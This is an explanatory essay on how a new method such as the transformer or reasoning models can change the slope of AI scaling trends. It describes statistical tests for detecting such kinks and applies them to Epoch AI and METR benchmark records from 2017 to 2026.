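A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. A recurrent network does this by reading one token at a time and updating a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. In the most successful kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adjustable gates control what the network erases from this memory, adds to it and passes on. The network can use a detail from several hundred words ago only if the memory still holds it. Training is also slow, because the network can't process the 500th token until it has finished the 499th.

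*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no such memory. It uses attention, which translation researchers had added to recurrent networks in 2014, to draw directly on any earlier token. During training it can process all the tokens in a passage at once. It scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German test, more than 2 points above the previous best, and took much less time to train.

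### Scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates this error to the computation C used in training:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is a floor that no amount of training can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast the error falls. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C, a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the law is a local empirical model and that the slope can differ between experimental conditions.

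If two methods have different slopes, their lines cross somewhere. In an invented example, the old method's error above the floor is 4 × C^(−0.04) and the new one's is 5 × C^(−0.06), with C counted in units of the smallest experiment.

| Computation (units) | Old method's error | New method's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| 10,000 | 2.77 | 2.88 |
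| 70,000 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.30 | 2.18 |

The errors are equal when C^0.02 = 5/4, so C = 1.25^50, or about 70,000 units. If a laboratory had tested both methods only up to 1,000 units, the new one would have had the higher error in every test. But the gap would have shrunk from 25% to 9%, and the laboratory could have extended the two fitted lines to predict a crossover at 70 times the size of its largest experiment.

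The date of the crossover depends on spending. If the largest training budgets start at 1,000 units and quadruple every year, they reach 70,000 in about three years. A company willing to pay for 70,000 units today could reach the crossover immediately. If budgets grow steadily and both methods are in use, the frontier curve has a kink but no jump, and on a logarithmic axis it becomes 1.5 times as steep (0.06/0.04).

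If nobody tries the new method until budgets reach 7 million units, the trend also jumps. The old method would then need ten times as much computation to match the new one, an increase that takes 1.7 years of budget growth.

The forecast is fragile because the two slopes are close. If the laboratory got the errors at one unit right but misjudged the difference between the exponents by up to 20% in either direction, it could put the crossover anywhere from 11,000 to 1.1 million units, a range of more than three years at the same budget growth.

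### What scaling experiments showed at the time

In December 2017, half a year after the transformer paper, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that the error of LSTM language models followed power laws in the amount of training data, rather than computation. They also tested a rather different recurrent design, and its exponent matched the LSTMs' to within about 1%. Better designs also lowered the error in translation, image recognition and speech recognition without changing the slope of the trend. They concluded that researchers could probably compare designs on small data sets and then scale up the best one.

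That advice works only if the lines are parallel and never cross, and Hestness and colleagues had not tested a transformer. In the illustrative case, a laboratory that followed the advice would have dropped the method that later wins.

The best-known comparison of the two designs is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found power laws for transformers that in some cases held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared them with transformers that had the same number of weights. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but predicted later ones less well, as one might expect of a network with a fixed memory. Because the comparison was by number of weights, it doesn't show the amount of computation at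 which transformers overtake LSTMs.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) comes closer to the illustrative case. Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon to predict the next moments of recorded speech. The error above the floor fell as computation grew, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so halving it took 64 times the computation with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake it if the trends continued. On text, transformers had already been outperforming LSTMs for years by 2021.

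### How much progress came from the transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran the comparison on text, as a function of computation. They trained three families of small models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, on the same web text: plain LSTMs of a kind available in 2012, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers without four later improvements. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Replacing the LSTM with the retro transformer changed the slope much more than adding the four later improvements did.

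The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measure it by how many times more computation an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same error.

| Where they compared the designs | Extra computation an LSTM needs |
| --- | --- |
| Higher error level, within the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Lower error level, within the experiments | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017 | About 77 times |
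| Training budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times |

They estimate that all the improvements they considered together made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because the gains multiply, they compare them by their logarithms, which gives the transformer 72% of the total (log 352 / log 3,360).

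At 10¹⁶ operations, near the bottom of their range, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. A rough calculation from their fitted curves puts the transformer's share of that gain at between a third and a half. This share rises with scale because the transformer's gain keeps growing while most of the smaller gains stay constant.

The 2023 figures are uncertain because they come from extending the fitted lines to budgets roughly a hundred thousand times larger than those in the experiments. If the difference between the exponents is wrong by 25%, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even when the error at 10¹⁶ operations is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

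In these experiments, unlike the illustrative case, the modern transformer was never behind the LSTM. Their fitted lines would meet at about 10¹³ operations, but that is a thousand times below the smallest budget in the fit, and power laws often fail for very small models. A researcher with a transformer in 2012 could probably have beaten a plain LSTM immediately. For text, forecasters had no warning because nobody had yet put the transformer design together, and more computation alone would not have revealed it.

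The growing advantage can also make one invention look like years of steady progress. Successive transformers of the same design become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM because their training compute grows, but they don't improve relative to a standard transformer.

### Whether the benchmarks show a kink

If budgets grew steadily, replacing an exponent of 0.067 with one of 0.093 would make the frontier curve about 1.4 times as steep. A bend that small is hard to find in noisy data.

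Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked for a kink in more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard text collections. Over that period, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. They then tested whether this rate had changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

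The date is also slightly too early for the transformer, which appeared in June 2017. The first transformer in their data of the type that now dominates language modelling is from 2018, and moving the dividing line to the start of that year makes the difference much less pronounced. There are few results from before 2017, so a handful of unusual ones could have produced the apparent break.

Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2 times (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2017 is about ten times larger, partly because they compare the transformer with a plain LSTM rather than the improved networks researchers were using by then. In Ho and colleagues' main model, every design has the same exponents, so the gain can grow only slightly with scale. But versions they tried with other kinds of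 exponents, including ones that change over time, fit the benchmark record nearly as well, so the record doesn't show whether the transformer changed the slope.

A bend in the raw scores may reflect larger training budgets as well as a new design. Ho and colleagues attribute 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the larger number of weights. Spending on training rose sharply in about 2018–2019, which would have steepened the curve even if the design had not changed. But the transformer probably encouraged that spending, because it was easier to train on many processors and improved more with each increase in budget.

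### One invention or several

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) predicted that LLMs would level off and that someone would develop a different approach, probably in the 2030s. People who expect such a replacement sometimes cite the transformer as a precedent, arguing that nobody could have reached it by gradually adjusting an earlier network. Others reply that it was the last of several steps. Attention was already three years old and had greatly improved translation. Skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, also came from earlier work. The transformer paper combined these ideas and added new ones, such as running several attention calculations in parallel.

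This history suggests that the transformer built on earlier work. "Attention Is All You Need" notes in its abstract that the best earlier systems already used attention. The transformer's gain of about 2 BLEU points was also modest. The best score on the English–German sentences discussed earlier rose by 4 points between 2015 and 2017, so 2 points was roughly one year's progress, though the transformer's gain was measured on a different test.

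Any one step could still have had a large effect on the slope. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had no attention, so their 72% covers everything that separates a 2012 network from an early transformer, including attention. Their experiments can't separate the effect of adding attention from that of removing recurrence, but they suggest that the many refinements made after 2017 mattered less than this group of changes.

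| Measurement | Transformers after recurrent networks |
| --- | --- |
| First published result | June 2017, 28.4 BLEU |
| Gap to the state of the art | More than 2 points ahead |
| Date of crossover | 2017; about 10¹³ operations by extrapolation on text |
| Jump in years at the old rate | Roughly 1 on translation, nearly 2 by Ho and colleagues' estimate |
| Slopes before and after | Exponents of 0.067 and 0.093; no clear change in the benchmark record |

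Forecasters had no warning if we count from the transformer's first result, and about three years if we count from the introduction of attention. But attention's early successes came in recurrent networks, so they gave forecasters reason to watch the idea without showing what would happen if the recurrence were removed.

### Forecasting from scaling measurements

A single comparison at small scale can therefore mislead, and a forecaster should ask how the gap between the methods changes with scale. Someone has to fund those measurements while the new method still looks unpromising. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might hurt performance in every affordable experiment and help only in much larger ones.

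A laboratory with a bigger budget needs less skill to find such methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. In the illustrative case, a version of the new method that wasted half its computation would still be 3.5 times as efficient as the old method at 7 million units, although it would lose at 70,000. The first public result may therefore come well after the crossover.

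An old method can also improve after a new one overtakes it. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with a redesigned recurrent network and describes the recurrent network's performance as competitive. The computation this network needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length. A crossover measured against the LSTMs of 2012 therefore doesn't show that attention will always outperform recurrence.

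Lower error is also only a rough guide to useful ability. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs matched transformers near the start of a passage, so a test on short texts could have missed the transformers' advantage on long documents. Droppo and Elibol left open whether lower error in their speech models would mean better speech recognition. Gundlach and colleagues' curves relate computation to gains in text prediction, but Forethought finds no published equivalent for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

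## Tests for telling a kink from a smooth curve

There were too few benchmark results to show whether the transformer had changed the trend in language modelling. Better data exists for recent AI systems. Epoch AI has combined about 40 benchmarks to score around 200 models, and analysts can look for trend changes in such scores using tests that economists developed. These tests can show within months that progress has departed from its earlier trend, but it is much harder to show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

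### Fitting and comparing the shapes

The usual method has four steps, on an axis where the old trend was straight:

1. Fit one straight line, choosing the level and slope that minimise the total squared distance between the line and the results.
2. Fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint. Try every possible date and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
3. Fit curves that accelerate smoothly, such as a parabola or an exponential.
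4. Compare the fits.

Closeness of fit can't settle the comparison, because two joined lines always fit at least as well as one. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for complexity. For n results, a total squared error S and a shape with k adjustable numbers,

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

and the shape with the lowest value wins. A single line has two adjustable numbers, a parabola three, and a broken line four (a level, two slopes and a date). With 20 results, a parabola beats the single line only if it cuts the squared error by 14%, and a broken line only if it cuts it by 26%.

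The BIC is less useful for choosing between a broken line and a parabola. In the earlier worked example, the slope goes from 6 to 14 points a year halfway through a five-year record. The best-fitting parabola is never more than 1.9 points from that kinked trend. If results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an analyst needs about 17 results before the difference in fit reaches even two standard deviations.

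Six months after the record ends, the parabola is 3.4 points above the broken line, and after a year the gap is more than 6 points. A better test is therefore to fit each shape to the early data and see how well it predicts later results.

Epoch AI compared the predictions of eight candidate shapes, ranging from a single line to a hyperbola. It fitted each shape to the results up to a certain date, predicted the later ones, then added one observation and repeated these steps. It ranked the shapes mainly by their prediction errors up to six months ahead, and checked whether dropping one result, or a tenth of the results, would change which shape ranked first. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the best shape.

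In such a test, the curve is fitted without the later data, but the analyst has already seen them. One of Epoch AI's candidates has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The first training period for the ECI ended in June 2024, before anyone outside the companies had seen a reasoning model, so nobody could have proposed that split at the time. The candidate's success is therefore weaker evidence than the success of a forecast published in advance.

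### Why a search for breaks finds them

Suppose the trend never changes and one new result arrives every month for two years. Each result has a 2.3% chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the line, so there is a 42% chance that at least one of the 24 will.

Searching for the best breakpoint creates a similar problem, because the analyst tries many dates and reports the one with the strongest result. Econometricians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. The Chow test is used when the date is chosen in advance. It compares the squared error of a single fit to all the data with the combined squared error of separate fits before and after that date. When the date is unknown, the analyst can run the test at every allowed date and take the largest value. This is called the Quandt or sup-F test.

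Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the thresholds for a change in one coefficient. In large samples, a test statistic above 3.84 has a 5% probability of arising by chance if the analyst chose the date beforehand. If the analyst searched for the date, the threshold rises to 8.85, so the change has to be about three standard errors instead of two.

The BIC only partly corrects for the search for a date, because it counts the date as one more adjustable number. With 20 results, its penalty for a second slope and a date is 6.0, below the standard threshold of 8.85, which it reaches only at about 84 results. This comparison is rough because the standard thresholds assume data without a time trend. Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that the theory behind them requires the explanatory variables to be stationary, so that their statistical behaviour stays the same over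 time. Calendar dates don't meet that condition, so an analyst of AI progress needs thresholds calculated for trends.

The search also leaves out the most recent results, which forecasters care about most. Breaks are hard to identify near the ends of a record, so analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of it. In a record of three and a half years with evenly spaced results, the search therefore can't find a break in the last six months. *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) finds that some tests can still detect changes near the ends of a record, but these tests can't make up for a lack of recent results.

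Even a very strong test result doesn't prove that a change was sudden. Zivot ran the sup-F test on several artificial data sets of 200 observations. In one, the slope tripled after observation 100, and the test gave a value of 374 and placed the break at observation 101. In another, the slope drifted at random throughout, with no break. The test still gave 113, far above the threshold, and placed a break at observation 77.

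Random shocks with lasting effects can also look like breaks. The tests above treat each result's deviation from the trend as temporary, but if every model builds on the last one, a lucky advance may raise all later scores. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists three major innovations in the field over the previous fifteen years, one of which is tests for distinguishing such drifting series from broken trends. A frontier curve is especially prone to this problem because it never falls, so a lucky score stays on it until another model does better.

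### How soon a kink becomes visible

In the earlier example, the slope rises from 6 to 14 points a year and the scatter is 1.5 points. The new line gains 8 points a year on the old one, so it is two standard deviations, or 3 points, above the old line after 3/8 of a year, or 4.5 months. In general, the new line takes 2s/(d − b) years to get that far above the old one, where s is the scatter, b is the old slope and d is the new slope.

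That assumes the analyst knows the old line exactly. In practice the old slope is an estimate, and its error grows as the analyst extends the line. Zivot's formula for forecast errors adds this uncertainty to the scatter of the new result. For old results spaced three months apart, it gives these delays:

| What the analyst knows about the old line | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| The exact line | 4.5 months |
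| Nine results over two years | 5.9 months |
| Five results over one year | 8.4 months |

A milder kink takes longer to detect. If the slope goes only from 6 to 9 points a year, the delay is a year even when the old line is known exactly. These delays also assume a typical result on the new line. They could be longer if the next model scores below that line or its developer doesn't publish a result for months.

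### The Rosetta Stone simulation

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a combined capability scale could reveal an acceleration. They simulated AI models whose true capability rose along a straight line until a chosen date and then faster. In one example, 600 models appeared over ten years and each took a quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone and fitted a broken line, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old one passed a set threshold.

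At a moderate noise level, they detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when all the models accelerated. This is close to the simple formula's result. Their example scatter is 0.05 capability units, and real frontier models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, so models improving at twice that rate would be two standard deviations above the old line after about two months.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

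In the simulation, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling. By the simple formula, it should have taken a third of the time, because it adds three times as much extra slope. Detection time may have depended mainly on how long it took for enough new results to arrive.

The method is prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration had a 10% chance of occurring in some period and the method always detected it, only about 23% of alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Applied to the actual record, it gave a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

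Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, also concedes that a single breakpoint is a simple case and that real accelerations might be more continuous. The simulation therefore shows how soon an analyst might notice faster progress, but not whether they could tell a kink from a smooth acceleration.

### Records and release dates

Plotting only record-setting models can make progress look faster when more companies compete. If five equally good models have scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will on average score 1.7 points above their shared level. With twenty models, it will score 2.8 points above. The 1.1-point difference equals about two months of progress at 6 points a year, which is too small to explain a large, lasting bend but could shift the apparent date of a break.

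Uneven release dates can cause larger errors. If a company improves steadily by 6 points a year but releases nothing for 18 months, its graph will show a flat stretch and then a 9-point step. An analyst whose record begins during the flat stretch may mistake the step for an acceleration. A burst of releases also gives that period more weight in an ordinary fit.

Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways: only the models that set records, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available each day, and a daily score that rises steadily from one record to the next. Its broad conclusions were the same in all four.

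Daily scores turn a few results into many points that aren't independent. If an analyst expands 20 results into 1,000 daily scores and applies the BIC as if each score were new evidence, a broken line has to cut the squared error by only 1.4% to get the better BIC, instead of the 26% needed with the original 20 results.

Another check is whether a break remains when some of the data is removed. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, compares one line with a broken line after removing a random 20% of METR's results, and repeats this a few thousand times. This can reveal a break that depends on a few unusual models, but not a fault that affects every result, such as one in METR's methodology, which the post raises as a possible cause of the change.

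### Benchmarks that fill up

Most benchmarks can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Below that range every model scores near zero, and above it every model scores near 100%. On a benchmark with a typical S-shaped curve, models at seven evenly spaced levels of capability might score 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the models' rate of improvement hasn't changed.

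Combining benchmarks reduces this problem. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability C for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply its scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). Estimated capability can then keep rising after scores on an old benchmark reach their maximum, as long as enough models have scores on both the old benchmark and its replacement.

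The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks somewhat. They also checked whether companies had inflated the scale by training for the benchmarks they report. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, or about two and a half months of progress, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

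### The objection that capability has no good y-axis

A combined scale still needs a unit. Lizka gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A 20-point jump means a model solved 60 more of them. The score alone can't show whether the cause was a large improvement in mathematical ability or one new skill that happened to make 60 similar problems solvable.

Lizka is more comfortable with METR's time horizon, since an hour of human work is a natural unit. Lewis doubts that this solves the problem, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability could produce exponential gains in time horizon. Lewis accepts that better scores usually mean better models, but argues that current measures can't show how much better, which anyone claiming a change in slope needs to know.

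The Epoch Capabilities Index has units only because its designers assume the same S-shaped formula for every benchmark. Lewis points out that a formula made of straight segments fits the data equally well. He thinks this choice mostly affects the details, and he is more worried about a change in the mix of benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones.

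Changing how an index weights different skills can bend its trend even when no skill is improving faster than before. Suppose reasoning has always improved by 14 points a year and other skills by 6. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 10% rises by 6.8 points a year. If its designers later raise that weight to 90%, the index rises by 13.2 points a year.

METR's task suite may have a similar seam, since roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are short software actions and most of the rest are longer pieces of work. Lewis observes that progress speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks. Longer tasks may magnify small improvements because every step has to succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate rises by 2 points on a one-step task but from 36% to 54% on a 20-step task.

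Two measures confirm each other less if they share a flaw. Suppose each has a 20% chance of showing a false acceleration. The chance that both do is 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the same flaw causes both errors, in which case the second measure adds no evidence. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon show an acceleration in 2024, and both may have switched to harder, more reasoning-heavy tasks at about the point where reasoning models took over. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only about three independent data points.

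Lewis calls his analysis far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really discriminate more sharply, and if so, the index might have accounted for this correctly. Older benchmarks may look less discriminating because most of the models tested on them were already near the top score. Lewis also did not recalculate the index with only the earlier or only the later benchmarks. His argument gives a specific reason to doubt that the 2024 acceleration has two independent confirmations, but it doesn't show that the acceleration wasn't real.

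### Plotting each method separately

The most informative check is to stop looking only at the frontier and draw a separate line for each method. If a crossover caused the bend, the old method should continue at its old slope while the new one climbs faster. Other explanations predict different results for old-method systems. In the worked example, where the frontier bends at a score of 115, the predictions are:

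| Cause of the bend | Old-method systems above 115 | Old-method systems still below 115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new method has a steeper line | 6 points a year | 6 points a year |
| The scale is stretched above 115 | 14 points a year | 6 points a year |
| The whole field speeds up | 14 points a year | 14 points a year |

A year after the crossover, the first two explanations predict results for the best old-method system that are 8 points apart, more than five times the scatter of a single result. One good measurement of an outdated system can therefore do more to tell them apart than many new records.

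The check requires a label for every system, and the right label is often unclear when several changes arrive together, as they did with the reasoning models of 2024. An old-method system can also benefit indirectly from the new method, for example if its developers train it on a newer system's outputs. Analysts should label each system by how it was built rather than how well it performed. If they do this before looking at the scores, they also don't have to search for a breakpoint or meet the higher threshold that such a search requires.

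The check also needs results for the old method after it has lost the lead, and a list of record-setters doesn't include them. For instance, all the models that set records on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 were reasoning models. Someone has to keep testing systems that are no longer the best, as the Edinburgh researchers did in 2016 when they reported phrase-based translation scores alongside the winning neural ones.

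Even then, the old method's trend may flatten because developers have stopped working on it, so its later scores could understate what further work would have achieved. The comparison is most reliable in the first year or so after the crossover, while some laboratories are still working to improve the old method.

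## Reasoning models since 2024

Companies kept releasing non-reasoning models for about half a year after reasoning models took the lead, so an analyst can draw a separate trend line for each kind and check whether the old trend continued as before.

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Earlier models such as its GPT-4o could write out intermediate steps when asked, but OpenAI trained o1 specifically to do so. It first tuned the model on examples of written reasoning, then improved that reasoning with reinforcement learning.

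Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fits a curve relating computation to test scores for older GPT models, then finds the point where the curve reaches o1's score. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much computation. Across several tests and model pairs, the figure was between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. By Ho and colleagues' rough conversion between computation and capability, a tenfold increase is worth about 1.1 years of progress at the pre-2024 rate.

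Part of that gain came from using more computation for each answer. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long, and the longer output contributed about as much to the gain as the new training did.

### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four metrics:

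- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from individual questions in several contests and benchmarks;
- the index built from WeirdML V2, the coding test with few attempts and no tools.

The eight candidate shapes were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a broken line whose parts meet, and five smoothly accelerating curves.

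The two separate lines predicted later results best across the first three metrics. On those metrics, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But on any one metric, several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that the change was sudden.

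The three metrics also overlap. FrontierMath problems, for example, count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, so those two agree partly because they share problems.

On WeirdML, the single straight line was the best model of the trend. That may reflect the unusual conditions of the test, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

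### The two lines on the ECI

Epoch AI refitted the two lines with data from 1 September 2026. It used only models that set a record for their kind: ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and thirteen reasoning models. The unrounded slopes are 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14.2 for reasoning models.

| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap in points | Gap in years at the old rate |
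| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 (extended) | 162.0 | 18.2 | 2.8 |

The initial jump was equivalent to about nine months of progress. The individual scores show a jump of similar size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from June 2024, and twelve weeks later o1-mini reached 136.6, about ten months ahead of the old trend.

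The jump looks slightly larger when comparing pairs of models built on the same base. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning version, R1, a month later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. The true jump may be larger still, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

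The steeper slope doesn't depend on the first reasoning models. Between the full version of o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 13.4 points a year. By mid-August 2026, the fitted line had reached 164.5 and no model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, but a pause of that length is well within the normal scatter.

The first result was not enough to identify the kink. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next non-reasoning record in mid-September 2024 runs from 127.4 to 137.8, so o1-mini's score was compatible with the old trend. The first score clearly outside the interval was o1's 142.7, three months later. A forecaster at the time would have been even less certain, because the interval relies on models released afterwards.

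However, non-reasoning models did not improve at a steady rate, as they should have if reasoning models caused the whole bend. Their record rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11.1 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Most of the second gain came from models released after o1-preview or only shortly before it, though Epoch AI classes them as non-reasoning.

One possible reason is that GPT-4's score is too high. The March 2023 version scored 126.2, and the June version scored 121.9. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, non-reasoning models improved by about 8 points in the following year and there was hardly any lull. Another is that non-reasoning models benefited from the new techniques, as V3 did.

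Epoch AI's labels become less reliable after February 2025 because it treats every later model as a reasoning model. This doesn't affect the steeper line much, since that line counts only record-setting models, but it leaves out later evidence about the old method. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025, four months before Moonshot released a separate reasoning version. The score was nearly 3 points above the extended non-reasoning line, so the old method had at least not stalled.

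### A break that comes before its cause

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one break to 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Ho and colleagues used a similar method and also found a break in April.

A simple explanation is that Epoch AI required the two parts of its broken line to meet. If the record jumped in September 2024, a connected line can't show the jump and has to steepen earlier to reach the later scores. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A forced meeting point in April is therefore about what one would expect if nothing had changed until September.

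The date is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval running from March 2023 to August 2024. The broken line scored better than the single line on the BIC in about 80% of resampled data sets, so the evidence for a change of slope is stronger than for any particular date.

METR's time horizon is more puzzling because it shows no jump when reasoning models arrived. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the measure and reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI dates that acceleration to October 2024, but other analysts put it earlier:

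- *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* finds a break in March 2024, or in April for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.
- Korenblit finds one in early 2024, but judges the broken line only slightly better than a straight one.
- A forum analysis that repeatedly dropped a fifth of the models put half of its breaks between late February and early May 2024, and almost none later.

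The horizons show why the date is so uncertain. The last column below projects forward from GPT-4 Turbo's 8.6-minute horizon in November 2023, using the 196-day doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for its whole series.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Horizon in minutes | Old trend in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 | 19 |
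| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 30 | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 | 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 | 121 |

By this comparison, METR's record stayed on the old trend until late 2024, which supports Epoch AI's October date. Within six weeks of o1-preview, a non-reasoning model again had the highest estimate, although the two estimates are too uncertain to rank the models confidently. METR had also slightly changed its test set-up for the two o1 models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

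The earlier dates depend heavily on a lull. GPT-4 Turbo's record stood for about half a year, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like the start of a faster trend when progress is measured from spring 2024, but not when it is measured from November 2023. Korenblit's slope rises nearly eightfold at the break, from 0.41 to 3.14, which suggests the segment before it is almost flat. A change in doubling time from seven months to four would raise the slope only 1.75-fold.

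### Explanations for an early break

Some analysts think that progress really did speed up before o1-preview. A forum discussion of METR's trend considered several causes.

Training on human ratings of answers, which made models more helpful and better at following instructions, came too early to explain a break in 2024. OpenAI was already using it in 2022.

Written reasoning was the leading candidate to explain the faster trend. Separate trend lines for models with and without written reasoning fit METR's data well, but some models without it already seemed to be on the faster trend. As the table shows, those models are also compatible with the old trend, so they aren't strong evidence against this explanation.

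Another suggestion was that companies began using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they trained models to reason at length. Participants pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time. It scored less than 1 point higher than GPT-4o's November 2024 version on the ECI, but its time horizon, which METR measures largely on software tasks, was twice as long. These results fit the suggestion, but better programming data could also have produced them.

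If the account is right, it also affects Epoch AI's two lines, because some of the models counted as non-reasoning would have used the new method. Including them would make the old slope look steeper and the jump look smaller than they really were.

The discussion also raised the possibility that the companies had kept a technique secret. The analyst thought a lasting change of slope would have become common knowledge by then. That seems reasonable for a secret shared by several companies for two years, but not for one kept by a single company for a few months, as OpenAI's work on o1 shows.

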